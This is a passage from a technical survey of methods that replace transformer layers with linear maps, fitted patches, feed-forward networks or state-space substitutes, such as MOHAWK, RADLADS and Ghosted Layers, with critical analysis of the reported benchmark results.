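The gate g is a logistic regression with d + 1 parameters. It computes a weighted sum of the entries of x and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Balogh trained it to identify the positions where the map's extra loss was below the median. In GPT-2 Medium, gates sent 25 to 56 percent of positions to the map while raising perplexity by less than 1 percent.

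The gates are nevertheless poor classifiers. Given one position of each kind, they rank the two correctly 54 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They succeed mainly because a wrong choice does little harm at most positions. If replacing the ninth MLP everywhere raises perplexity by 1.6 percent, sending a random 40 percent of positions to the map should raise it by about 0.6 percent. Balogh gives no perplexity for random routing. The best gates seem to beat it, since the gated model had slightly lower perplexity than the original in 4 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium and 11 of 36 in GPT-2 Large. But the largest improvement in GPT-2 Medium is 0.10 percent, and Balogh picked the best of several gate designs for each layer, which favours lucky results. For the test with gates in all 23 layers switched on together, the published summary lists the arithmetic saved but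 not the perplexity.

Whether a position needs the MLP's nonlinear computation depends on the context, and a list of words can't predict it. At first the gates appeared to separate function words such as "the" and "of" from content words. Balogh checked this by listing 221 tokens that seemed to need the 13th MLP on one sample of Wikipedia and measuring them again on other text. In a second Wikipedia sample, 149 of them occurred often enough to test. Only 47 of these still needed the MLP, and for 40 the map now did better. The correlation between the two samples was 0.04, and with a collection of fiction it was −0.06. A gate given only what earlier layers had added to a token's vector did almost as well as one given the whole vector.

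### Does removing the nonlinearity improve the model?

Balogh claims that some MLPs in GPT-2 Medium are "actively harmful". The evidence comes from replacing the MLPs of blocks 11 to 14 with frozen linear maps and training the rest of the network on 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose from 22.98 to 27.09 after the replacement, then fell to 20.64 after 2,000 training steps, 10.2 percent lower than the original model's.

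Ordinary fine-tuning explains this improvement. Balogh also trained the unmodified model with the full training budget of the later experiments, and its perplexity fell by 14.8 percent. The perplexity of the version with four linear layers, trained for longer, fell by only 13.5 percent, so the model did slightly worse without the nonlinearity.

A third version did beat the control. After the first round of training, Balogh froze the model and trained gates that blend each linear map with the original MLP, and perplexity fell by 17.3 percent to 19.00. On average, the gates gave the linear path 64 percent of the weight. But this network still uses all four MLPs, with a linear map added beside each, so the result supports only the narrower claim that a mixture can work better than the MLP alone. By the same figures, it is about 3 percent better than plain fine-tuning, but Balogh gives no error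 bars. All of these gains are on Wikipedia text. On LAMBADA, a collection of fiction, perplexity rose by 38.6 percent in the version with frozen maps and by 19.7 percent in the gated one.

A smaller experiment has the same weakness. Balogh replaced middle MLPs one after another and trained the remaining layers for 50 steps each time. After five replacements, perplexity was 27.17, the same as at the start, and Balogh counts these five as harmless. But perplexity had fallen by 8.8 percent after the first replacement and its 50 steps, so the training on Wikipedia was probably hiding some of the damage. After twelve replacements, perplexity was 71.9 percent above the original.

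### Computing a substitute from the weights

A map fitted to recorded text depends on the text as well as the layer. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) instead assume that the MLP's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional bell curve, and calculate the best-fitting polynomial directly from the weights. The data affect the polynomial only through the mean of the inputs and their covariance, which measures how they vary together.

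For a linear substitute the calculation is short. Let zᵢ be the number that reaches hidden unit i, that is, entry i of W₁x + b₁. If x is Gaussian, so is zᵢ, and a result called Stein's lemma gives

Cov(σ(zᵢ), xⱼ) = E[σ′(zᵢ)] · Cov(zᵢ, xⱼ)

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function and E stands for the average over inputs. Putting this into the least-squares formula cancels the covariance of the inputs and leaves

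W = W₂ D W₁

D is a diagonal matrix of average slopes, so the best linear map is the original MLP with each unit's activation function replaced by its average slope. For ReLU, the average slope is the fraction of inputs on which the unit is active.

A quadratic substitute adds a coefficient for every product of two inputs, and it can be much more accurate than a linear one. For a single ReLU whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, the best line is about 0.5x + 0.4 and leaves 27 percent of the variance unexplained, while the best quadratic, about 0.2x² + 0.5x + 0.2, leaves 3 percent. But with 1,024 inputs there are 524,800 products for each output, so a quadratic substitute for an MLP in GPT-2 Medium would have about 64 times as many parameters as the MLP. Belrose and Rigg consider quadratics the highest-degree polynomials that are feasible to compute for large networks.

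They tested the idea on a small network with one hidden layer that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They measured the fit on artificial images drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit. The quadratic explained more than 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs even at the end of training. The linear fit began to worsen sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept worsening until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit hardly changed. This suggests that the network first learned a nearly linear function and then added mostly quadratic structure.

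A substitute that fits a network well on typical inputs may behave differently on unusual ones, so Belrose and Rigg built adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. The linear map turns 784 pixel values into ten class scores, so it can depend on at most ten directions in the space of images. Belrose and Rigg found these directions with a singular value decomposition, which ranks them by their effect on the scores, and erased them from every test image. Erasing four reduced the original ReLU network's accuracy to below 50 percent. Erasing all ten reduced it to nearly chance, although people could still read the digits.

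This is stronger evidence than explained variance, because an attack designed on the substitute worked on a network that had not been trained on such images. A comparison with ten other directions, such as those along which the images vary most, would have made it stronger. MNIST is also an unusually favourable case, because people find it hard to tell real digits from samples of a Gaussian mixture fitted to them. The vectors inside a language model may not fit such a mixture as well. Belrose and Rigg suggest applying the method to transformers but did not test it on one.

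### Linear maps for whole blocks

Researchers also replace whole blocks, attention included, with linear maps. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map predicts the vectors leaving a block from those entering it. They subtract the average from each set of vectors, scale each set to total length 1 and compute

linearity score = 1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

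where the rows of X are the inputs and the rows of Y are the outputs. Scores were close to 1 in every language model they tested, and the headline figure is 0.99. When they subtracted each block's input from its output and scored only the update, linearity dropped considerably.

As with cosine similarity, the unchanged input inflates the score. In y = x + u, a linear map reproduces x perfectly, so the only error is the part of the update u that it can't predict:

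1 − score = FVU of u × (variance of u / variance of y)

If the update accounts for 1 percent of the output's variance, the score is 0.99 even when the linear map predicts nothing about the update, so a block can score 0.99 when its own computation is far from linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues also point to small updates as the cause of high scores, since they found that blocks add little compared with the norm of the residual stream.

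In one experiment, they trained small models with an extra penalty that pushed the vectors before and after each block to point in similar directions. The blocks became less linear, even though their inputs and outputs became more similar. Razzhigaev and colleagues hypothesize that the model made up for the smaller differences with more nonlinear processing. The model with 650 million parameters also scored higher with the penalty, averaging 46.06 instead of 43.33 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests.

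They also removed the most linear layers from models such as OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta. Replacing those layers with fitted linear maps, followed by training to imitate the original layers, raised perplexity less than removing them without a replacement.

*Jump to Conclusions* replaces all the layers after a given point in the network with one linear map. For each pair of layers in a 48-layer GPT-2, the paper fits a matrix to vectors from 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, using one random position per sentence. At nearly every layer, the map agreed with the full model's top prediction more often than passing the early vector straight to the output step did, by over 20 percentage points up to layer 44. From early layers, the map agreed 28 to 45 percent of the time. So the early vectors already contain much of the final answer in a form that a matrix can extract, but the skipped layers still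 change the prediction on most tokens. In BERT, a model that fills in missing words, the map recovered a substantial share of the predictions from the first ten layers, where the unchanged vectors were almost useless.

The same paper replaces single parts of the blocks and finds that replacing attention does the least harm. This is surprising because the matrix that replaces attention can't move information between positions. Much of what attention adds at a position may be predictable from the vector already there.

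Cannistraci and colleagues compared deleting blocks with replacing them by linear maps in vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. They used 500 training images to fit one matrix to a block or run of blocks, and applied that matrix to every token. They then trained a new final classifier on the altered network. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent for DeiT-S and DINO-B, which have 12 blocks each, and ViT-L, which has 24.

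| Model | Blocks replaced | Intact | Deleted | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 2nd | 73.85 | 64.02 | 62.32 |
| DeiT-S | 4th and 5th | 73.85 | 63.74 | 69.87 |
| DeiT-S | 12th | 73.85 | 73.67 | 73.78 |
| DINO-B | 2nd | 74.52 | 65.47 | 73.43 |
| DINO-B | 7th | 74.52 | 28.84 | 73.01 |
| DINO-B | 2nd to 5th | 74.52 | 3.58 | 27.70 |
| ViT-L | 5th | 78.55 | 77.32 | 78.36 |
| ViT-L | 19th to 24th | 78.55 | 66.81 | 66.87 |

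Replacing the last block of DeiT-S with a linear map provides little evidence about whether the block is linear, because the model performs almost as well without it. Replacing the 7th block of DINO-B provides much more. For the last six blocks of ViT-L, the map does no better than deletion, so the fitted matrix doesn't capture whatever they contribute to accuracy.

In the second block of DeiT-S, the linear map surprisingly did worse than deletion. Deletion is itself a linear map, the identity, so the least-squares map fits the recorded vectors at least as well. It can still harm the network more, since small squared errors may fall in directions that later blocks rely on. Fitting the map on 4,000 images didn't solve the problem.

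In the six models tested, the blocks that were easy to replace differed by model family. Replacing early blocks hurt DeiT models most, replacing late blocks hurt DINO models most, and replacing middle blocks hurt ViT models least. These patterns were nearly the same on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, so they depend more on the model than on the data. Cannistraci and colleagues attribute them to architecture. But DeiT and ViT have almost the same architecture and differ mainly in their training, so training must matter too. Larger models lost less accuracy. On ImageNet, the worst single replacement lowered accuracy by 17.02 percent in the small models and 9.17 percent in the larger ones, excluding one outlier in DINO-B.

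The new classifier can compensate for some of the damage, although tests with the original classifiers gave consistent results. Small trained networks did no better overall than the linear map as substitutes. For the last six blocks of ViT-L, a small MLP reached only 57.60 percent, but it was trained for just 300 steps, so this is weak evidence about how well a nonlinear substitute could work.

### Patches for deleted runs of blocks

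Engineers can replace several consecutive blocks with a single linear map. The map takes the vector h that would have entered the first of these blocks and approximates the vector h′ that the last one would have produced.

LLM-Streamline removes the run of consecutive layers whose input and output are most similar and replaces it with a lightweight module. Bahri and colleagues quote an earlier comparison in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MMLU score fell from 68.04 to 45.5 percent when the method removed 20 percent of the model. The comparison doesn't include a model with the same amount removed and no replacement, so it doesn't show how much the module contributed.

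Shopkhoev and colleagues' ReplaceMe keeps the last block before the gap and transforms only the output of its MLP:

h′ ≈ a + Tm

Here m is the MLP's output and a is the stream just before the MLP adds to it. T acts only on m, so it can be merged into the MLP's last weight matrix without adding parameters or computation. But T can't use any information in a that is missing from m.

Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, fit the whole vector instead:

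h′ ≈ h + Mh

This is the regression from the start of the section, with the lost updates as the target and almost no penalty. In Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, the matrix M has about 16.8 million entries, and 32 passages of 2,048 tokens are enough to fit it. An earlier method, LinearPatch, also works on h but only rescales its coordinates after a fixed rotation. The table compares the two methods after removing one run of layers, chosen by LLM-Streamline's rule. Accuracy is the average over nine sets of questions, on which guessing would score about 36 percent. Perplexity is the average over three collections of text.

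| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, 7 of 32 removed | Perplexity | Accuracy, 11 of 32 removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the gap | 42.60% | 2,398 | 44.68% | 5,828 |
| LinearPatch | 53.27% | 66.1 | 52.39% | 252.5 |
| ReplaceMe | 59.68% | 35.7 | 51.58% | 204.1 |
| Ghosted Layers | 60.01% | 27.8 | 53.92% | 74.0 |

The intact model scored 67.77 percent with a perplexity of 8.50. Adding a single matrix recovered more than two thirds of the accuracy lost by removing seven blocks, but perplexity was still more than three times that of the intact model. The patch slows the model very little. Processing 2,048 tokens took 363 milliseconds in the intact model, 287 with seven blocks deleted and 292 with the patch added.

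The gain of 17 points is so large partly because the model scored so poorly after plain deletion. When Yun and colleagues chose the seven blocks by block influence instead, plain deletion scored about 57 percent, and patches raised this by only about 3 points, to 60.45. The patched models scored almost the same with either choice of blocks. In Qwen3-14B, with 13 of 40 blocks removed, the patch raised accuracy from 42.71 to 44.80 percent, far below the intact model's 71.22.

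Yun and colleagues also tested which parts of M matter. Keeping only its diagonal, so that each coordinate of h could change only in proportion to itself, gave 43.89 percent, hardly better than no patch. Most of the correction therefore comes from mixing coordinates. The test is a little unfair to the simpler patches, because the team took them from the full matrix instead of fitting each one separately.

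SHIFT-LLM fits a separate patch for every deleted block, so it also works when the blocks are scattered. Each patch predicts the block's update as Ah + b. Bahri and colleagues compress A into the product of two thin matrices, which reduces it from 16.8 million numbers to about half a million in a model with d = 4,096. In Qwen2-1.5B, the compressed patches scored as well as the full ones. When deleted blocks are neighbours, their patches merge exactly into one, because applying two linear maps in a row is itself a linear map.

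Accuracy depended heavily on what the patches were fitted to predict. In Qwen2-1.5B, patches that predicted the update raised average accuracy from 45.78 to 46.85 percent, while patches that predicted the whole output vector lowered it to 36.96. Bahri and colleagues attribute the gap to the better inductive bias of keeping the original input. But without a penalty, the two fits would give the same map, since predicting h′ with I + A leaves the same error as predicting h′ − h with A. The difference must come from the compression or from the penalty, which pulls the update fit towards copying its input and the whole-output fit towards zero.

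They tested four models with six ways of choosing which quarter of the blocks to delete, and patches raised the average score in 22 of the 24 cases. Most gains were small:

| A quarter of the blocks removed | Deleted | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, deepest blocks except the last | 43.33% | 59.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, blocks that raise perplexity least | 61.17% | 62.21% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, blocks with the smallest weights | 40.72% | 47.59% |
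| Vicuna-7B, blocks that raise perplexity least | 55.34% | 50.92% |

In Llama, deleting well-chosen blocks without adding patches worked better than deleting poorly chosen blocks and patching the gaps. In direct comparisons, Bahri and colleagues' patches outscored ReplaceMe in all eight settings, and ReplaceMe did worse than plain deletion in four of them.

Patches can also make a model worse. In Vicuna-7B, patching the gap left by the deepest blocks raised perplexity from 43.94 to 71.37, and fitting the patches on other kinds of text didn't remove the loss of accuracy. When the team deleted random blocks from Qwen2-1.5B, patches lowered accuracy from 38.22 to 36.07 percent. Bahri and colleagues suspect that such blocks perform more nonlinear computation or move more information between positions. A patch can't perform nonlinear computation, and it can't move information between positions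 because it computes each position's correction from that position's vector alone.

Training the pruned model makes the patches much less important. Bahri and colleagues deleted the Llama model's deepest blocks and then fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weights. The fine-tuned model averaged 59.98 percent without patches and 61.12 percent with them, so training reduced the patches' advantage from 15.74 points to 1.14.

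## Replacing layers with smaller or different trained networks

Researchers use small networks trained by gradient descent to replace the parts of a model that a linear map approximates poorly, especially attention. Studies differ in how much of the surrounding network they also retrain, and the more they retrain, the less we can infer about the original layer from a good score.

### Swapping modules at random

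Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-of-Theseus*, replaced the layers of a transformer gradually, during training. They divided the 12 layers of BERT-base into six modules of two layers each and gave every module a one-layer substitute, which started as a copy of one of BERT's first six layers. At each training step, a random draw decides whether module i or its substitute runs:

yᵢ = rᵢ Sᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) + (1 − rᵢ) Mᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

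Here Mᵢ is the original module, Sᵢ is the substitute, and rᵢ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The original modules stay frozen. Six modules allow 64 mixtures, so each substitute has to work next to both original modules and other substitutes. During training, p rises steadily to 1, and the six substitutes then train together without the originals.

The training loss measures only errors on the task, not how closely a substitute matches the layers it replaces. The substitute stays close to the original because the frozen layers around it have to be able to use its output. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the six-layer model scored 81.2, compared with 82.5 for the full BERT, and ran 1.94 times as fast. BERT's first six layers, fine-tuned on their own, scored 77.2, so swapping closed about three quarters of the gap between them and the full model. Ordinary distillation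 from the full model's outputs reached 78.5. Raising p gradually helped most on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, where the model scored 51.1, compared with 44.4 when p was constant.

Xu and colleagues also put one substitute at a time into the otherwise intact BERT. On two of three tests, replacing the first module lowered the score most, by 3.37 and 2.65 points, while replacing any other module lowered it by at most 1.41. On the third test, each of the six replacements lowered the score by about a point or less.

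All these models were trained on labelled answers for the task they were tested on. The substitutes may therefore have learned to do the task directly instead of reproducing what the original layers computed, and we can't tell which from accuracy scores.

### Feed-forward networks in place of attention

The substitute for an MLP takes only the vector at one position as input, but attention's output depends on the vectors at many positions, and their number changes with the length of the text.

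Bozic, Dordevic and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Attention*, dealt with this by fixing the length. They used a small translation transformer, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder produces the translation. Self-attention moves information within each sentence, and cross-attention carries it from the source sentence to the decoder. For every attention part, they recorded the inputs and outputs and trained a network with one hidden layer to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Each network takes the whole sentence at once, padded with zeros to 50 words of 128 numbers each, for a total of 6,400 inputs. They then inserted the networks into the transformer without retraining the rest.

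The table gives BLEU scores for German-to-English translation. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 1. The intact model scored 0.324.

| Attention replaced | Smallest networks | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | 0.235 | 0.327 |
| Decoder self-attention | 0.305 | 0.323 |
| All self-attention | 0.222 | 0.321 |
| Cross-attention | 0.036 | 0.130 |
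| All attention | 0.027 | 0.134 |

The largest networks replaced all self-attention with almost no loss, but none could replace cross-attention. Bozic and colleagues suspect that a shallow network can't express the more complex interaction between two sentences. Cross-attention may also be harder to replace because it is the decoder's only access to the source sentence, so nothing else can make up for errors there. The decoder seems to need its self-attention much less, since even the smallest networks kept 94 percent of the score. Bozic and colleagues did not test the model with self-attention deleted, so it isn't clear how much those small networks contributed.

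The substitutes are much larger than the layers they replace. One attention layer in this model has about 60,000 parameters, while the substitutes for self-attention have between 320,000 and 41 million. Attention applies the same matrices at every position, but the feed-forward network needs separate weights for each position. A network built for 50 words can't process a longer input, and raising the limit to 500 words would require ten times as many weights, even with the same number of hidden units.

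The smallest encoder networks scored 0.235 only because Bozic and colleagues left the residual addition in place. A network of the same size scored 0.010 when it had to produce the sum of the attention output and its own input. Judging by its parameter count, such a network has about 25 hidden units, far too few to copy the 6,400 numbers in its input.

This small study used short sentences and appeared as a student abstract at the AAAI conference. Bozic and colleagues conclude that transformers don't necessarily need attention, but that current training methods can't produce these attention-free networks from scratch. For images, however, attention-free networks can be trained from scratch. *Do You Even Need Attention?* (Melas-Kyriazi, 2021) replaced attention in an image classifier with feed-forward layers applied across patches. The classifier reached 74.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet,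 compared with 77.9 and 79.9 percent for two transformers of similar size. These feed-forward layers need inputs of a fixed length, which isn't a problem here because every image has the same number of patches.

### Softmax and linear attention

A language model has to handle texts of any length, so most substitutes for its attention process tokens one by one and keep a running memory of fixed size. Linear attention is the simplest of these. In ordinary softmax attention, the output at position t is

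o_t = Σ_{s≤t} exp(q_t · k_s / √d_k) v_s / Σ_{s≤t} exp(q_t · k_s / √d_k)

The exponential ties each query to each key, so the model has to compute a score for every pair. A text of T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 pairs. Linear attention replaces the exponential with φ(q_t) · φ(k_s), where φ is a function that transforms queries and keys separately. The query then comes out of the sum:

S_t = S_{t−1} + φ(k_t) v_tᵀ

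z_t = z_{t−1} + φ(k_t)

o_t = S_tᵀ φ(q_t) / (z_t · φ(q_t))

The model adds each new token to the matrix S and the vector z, and can then discard its key and value. If φ leaves the number of entries unchanged and values are as long as keys, the costs for one head are:

| | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for T tokens, in proportion to | T² d_k | T d_k² |
| Numbers in memory after T tokens | 2T d_k | d_k² + d_k |

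A text 100 times as long takes about 10,000 times the computation with softmax attention and 100 times with linear attention. With d_k = 128 and 32,000 tokens, softmax attention stores about 8.2 million numbers per head, while linear attention stores 16,512.

But a memory of fixed size makes exact recall difficult. Suppose one earlier token has a score of 10 for the current query and 1,000 others have a score of 0. Softmax attention gives the matching token a weight of e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 1,000), or 96 percent. A linear attention whose weights are proportional to 1 + score, the straight-line approximation of the exponential near zero, gives it 11/1,011, or about 1 percent. A better φ can sharpen the weights, but S still has a fixed number of entries to hold information about all the earlier tokens. At most 128 vectors with 128 entries each can all be at right angles to one another, so beyond that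 number, the stored tokens start to interfere.

State-space models add a way to forget. Mamba-2, a widely used one, updates its memory by

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

where the network computes α_t from the input. A small α_t clears out old content, and α_t = 1 gives linear attention without the denominator. RWKV, another family of such models, uses more elaborate updates.

*Composing Linear Layers from Irreducibles* keeps the softmax and builds only the query, key and value matrices out of rotations, so the recall problem doesn't arise. The number of parameters in these matrices grows with log² d instead of d², and they performed about as well as other compressed matrices. However, the model still has to compare every pair of tokens, and the paper describes the method as not yet a drop-in replacement.

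### Converting a trained transformer in stages

Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, developed a conversion method called MOHAWK. It relies on the fact that softmax attention and Mamba-2 both compute outputs of the form Y = MX, where X holds one vector per token and M is a T × T matrix that says how much each token contributes to each other token. Only the way of computing M differs. The method has three stages:

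1. Match the mixing matrices. For each layer, training minimises ‖M_teacher(u) − M_student(u)‖, the root of the summed squared differences between entries. The input u is the output of the teacher's previous layer. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) points out that a state-space model normally never writes out its matrix, so this stage has to construct it for the comparison.
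2. Match the outputs. Training minimises ‖Attention(u) − Student(u)‖ for the whole attention part, including the matrices around the mixing step. Because u always comes from the teacher, all layers can train in parallel.
3. Train the whole model. The student takes over the teacher's MLPs, embeddings and other weights, and training brings its next-token probabilities close to the teacher's.

Bick and colleagues converted Phi-1.5, a Microsoft language model with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, into Phi-Mamba. They used 80 million tokens in the first stage, 160 million in the second and 2.76 billion in the third. Phi-Mamba averaged 62.6 percent on six tests, compared with 64.9 percent for Phi-1.5 and 59.6 percent for a Mamba-2 model of similar size trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens.

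They also tested which stages matter, using 5 billion tokens in each test. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on a copy of Phi-1.5 with ordinary attention but random attention weights.

| Stages | Mamba-2 in all layers | Mamba-2 in 20 layers, attention in 4 | New attention in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 only | 53.3% | 58.1% | 63.1% |
| 3 only | 54.5% | 60.4% | 59.9% |
| 2 and 3 | 62.3% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
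| 1, 2 and 3 | 62.7% | 64.0% | 64.9% |

The copy with new attention recovered the teacher's full score, so the procedure can restore everything these tests measure. The Mamba-2 version scored 2.2 points lower, probably because of the Mamba-2 mechanism itself.

Matching each layer's outputs was not enough for Mamba-2. With the second stage alone, the model scored 75.4 percent on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, close to the teacher's 75.6. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it scored only 18.9 percent, compared with the teacher's 53.4. Predicting that word usually requires information from much earlier in the passage, and the substitutes may have failed to carry that information forward.

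*LoLCATs* (2024) converts models with much less training. It uses only 40 million tokens, first training the new attention to match the original and then training with LoRA instead of updating the whole model. The paper reports that its models of about a billion parameters score higher than Phi-Mamba, including the version that keeps four attention layers.

Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They copied the teacher's query, key, value and output matrices into the new layers, then trained each new layer to match the outputs of the teacher's layer over 100 million tokens. Next they trained the whole model to match the teacher's probabilities, usually for 250 to 700 million tokens, and finished with 100 million tokens of longer text. Converting the 7-billion-parameter model took about seven hours on eight graphics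 processors, and they report that the largest conversion cost less than 2,000 dollars.

Goldstein and colleagues' results contradict MOHAWK's on two points. Goldstein's team found no benefit from matching the mixing matrices first, whereas Bick and colleagues found a small one (from 62.3 to 62.7 percent in the table). Goldstein's team also found that freezing the MLPs and embeddings while training on the teacher's probabilities made the model significantly worse, whereas Bick and colleagues could freeze everything except the new layers at that stage without much loss. The two teams used different teachers, substitutes and amounts of training, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the MLPs have to adapt because the new layers use the residual stream differently. If so, part of the success comes from changes outside the replaced layers.

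### How much knowledge and recall survive

The six tests in MOHAWK's average don't include the MMLU exam. Goldstein and colleagues collected MMLU results for several conversions. Guessing scores 25 percent.

| Conversion | Softmax attention kept | Training tokens | MMLU, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOHAWK, Phi-1.5 | None | 3 billion | 41.8 → 24.2 |
| LoLCATs, Llama 3 8B | None | 40 million | 66.6 → 23.8 |
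| LoLCATs, Llama 3.1 8B | Nearby tokens only | 40 million | 66.1 → 54.9 |
| Mamba in the Llama, Llama 3 8B | None | 20 billion | 63.9 → 45.2 |
| Mamba in the Llama, Llama 3 8B | Half | 20 billion | 63.9 → 55.7 |
| RADLADS, Qwen2.5 7B, linear attention | None | 350–700 million | 71.7 → 54.9 |
| RADLADS, Qwen2.5 7B, RWKV-7 variant | None | 350–700 million | 71.7 → 68.2 |

Phi-Mamba lost only 2.3 points on the six-test average, but it lost all of its teacher's ability on MMLU. Deleting layers often had the opposite effect, with MMLU scores holding up while others fell, and a single average would have hidden either failure.

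The two RADLADS rows show that the choice of substitute matters. The same general procedure and teacher gave 54.9 percent with ordinary linear attention and 68.2 percent with a variant of RWKV-7, which has a more flexible memory update. A poor result with linear attention is therefore weak evidence that a layer needs softmax attention.

Many engineers keep some attention layers and convert the rest. In *Mamba in the Llama* (2024), models scored 45.2 percent on MMLU with no attention kept, 50.8 with one eighth, 53.7 with a quarter and 55.7 with half. The hybrid with half its attention kept 79 percent of its teacher's margin above guessing, but the RADLADS model kept 92 percent with no softmax attention. The comparison isn't clean because the teachers differ, but the conversion method seems to matter at least as much as the share of attention kept.

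The position of the remaining attention layers seems to matter too. When Bick and colleagues kept four of Phi-1.5's 24 attention layers, the model averaged 64.0 percent on the six tests if the four were spread through the network (layers 5, 12, 17 and 23), 62.6 percent if they were the first four, and 62.2 percent if they were the last four. But differences of about a point may be due to chance, since models with one or two attention layers averaged 61.8 and 62.3 percent, no better than the 62.7 percent for a model with none. The group's final hybrid averaged 66.0 percent on five of the tests, close to the teacher's 67.2 percent.

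Most of these tests use short texts, on which a fixed-size memory is least likely to fail, so a good MMLU score doesn't show that a converted model can recall a detail from a long document. Goldstein and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens in the first two training steps. The resulting model reproduced most of the teacher's benchmark performance but made poor use of context, so they added a step with passages of 16,384 tokens. They also tested some models on finding a passkey hidden in a long text and on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. They report that these tests exposed limits of the conversion, especially on complex tasks with long sequences. When they converted Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning, the student gained less from additional reasoning than its teacher did.

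### Which attention layers are easiest to replace

In *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose that attention is easier to replace where it is sparse, meaning that only a few tokens have much influence. They tested two substitutes, Mamba and the LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network), in DeiT image transformers of three sizes. Each substitute processes the image patches in both directions, because attention in these models isn't limited to earlier positions.

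They replaced the attention in one group of three consecutive layers at a time and trained only the new parts, with the same budget for each group. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Layers replaced | Tiny, Mamba | Tiny, LSTM | Base, Mamba | Base, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 72.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| 1st to 3rd | 71.5 | 66.9 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| 4th to 6th | 70.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
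| 7th to 9th | 71.3 | 70.1 | 81.1 | 74.9 |
| 10th to 12th | 72.2 | 71.1 | 81.8 | 76.2 |
| All | 69.5 | 62.7 | 79.7 | 73.8 |

The last three layers, which have the sparsest attention, were the easiest to replace in every model. Ren and colleagues report that later layers are consistently easier to replace than earlier ones. This is true for the LSTM, but with Mamba the first three layers were easier to replace than the next three in all three model sizes.

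Depth could explain the result as well as sparsity does, because the two change together. The last layers may also matter less, since Cannistraci and colleagues could delete the last block of a small DeiT model with almost no loss. Ren and colleagues do not report a result for deleting the attention, so the perfect score for Mamba in the last three layers may be weak evidence of how simple those layers are.

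To vary sparsity directly, they used a method that drops unimportant patches as the image passes through the network. When they replaced all the attention in the smallest DeiT, the student's accuracy came closer to the teacher's as both models kept fewer patches. This is better evidence because the sparsity changes while the set of replaced layers stays the same. But dropping patches also makes the teacher less accurate and leaves both models with less information to mix, so the gap should narrow somewhat anyway.

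Replacing attention doesn't always save time. Using Mamba instead of attention in the last three layers of the small DeiT slowed the model to an estimated 0.85 times its original speed on ordinary images. On larger images, which have about three times as many patches, the model with Mamba ran 1.22 times as fast as the original. Also dropping about 30 percent of the patches raised this to 1.71 times, compared with 1.51 times for dropping patches and keeping attention.

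With enough additional training, Mamba can replace all the attention. After 200 epochs of training for the new parts and 100 more for the whole network, the smallest model scored 73.4 percent, slightly above the original's 72.2. The largest model's score fell from 81.8 to 80.5. The original models did not get the extra 300 epochs, so the small gain is not evidence that Mamba is better than attention.

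A smaller, more controlled experiment shows that sparse attention can also be hard to replace. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* trains transformers to predict the next state of simple systems in which each state is a fixed matrix times the previous one. The researchers trained a linear attention layer to reproduce the outputs of one softmax attention layer, then replaced the original with it. When they replaced the second layer or a later one, the prediction error hardly changed, provided that the states had enough dimensions, but the substitute failed in the first layer.

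The first layer's attention is extremely sparse. Each token attends only to itself and the one before it, which lets the layer copy the previous state into the current position. Copying requires nearly all the weight to fall on chosen tokens, and the exponential in softmax attention makes this easy. A recurrent network could presumably do this easily too, since it only has to remember the last token. So how easily sparse attention can be replaced depends on the substitute.

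The result for the later layers is unusually informative because the researchers had reason to expect it. They had shown mathematically that linear attention can fit a linear model to the earlier states by gradient descent, and they suspected that trained transformers do the same. If those layers had depended on sharp softmax weights, linear attention should have failed there too. But the result may not extend to language models, which often have to retrieve a particular word, because the task is linear and the experiment replaces only one layer at a time.

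### How errors build up

When several layers are replaced, each substitute receives inputs that earlier substitutes have already distorted. Let F_ℓ be block ℓ of the original network, including the residual addition, and S_ℓ its replacement. The vector after block ℓ is x_ℓ in the original and x̃_ℓ in the altered network. Their difference has two parts:

x̃_ℓ − x_ℓ = [S_ℓ(x̃_{ℓ−1}) − S_ℓ(x_{ℓ−1})] + [S_ℓ(x_{ℓ−1}) − F_ℓ(x_{ℓ−1})]

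The second bracket is the substitute's own error on the original input, which layer-by-layer training tries to reduce. Suppose its length is at most ε in every block. The first bracket is the earlier error after it has passed through the substitute. Suppose a substitute can lengthen a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most γ, its gain. With e_ℓ for the length of the total error,

e_ℓ ≤ γ e_{ℓ−1} + ε

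The error starts at zero, so after n replaced blocks

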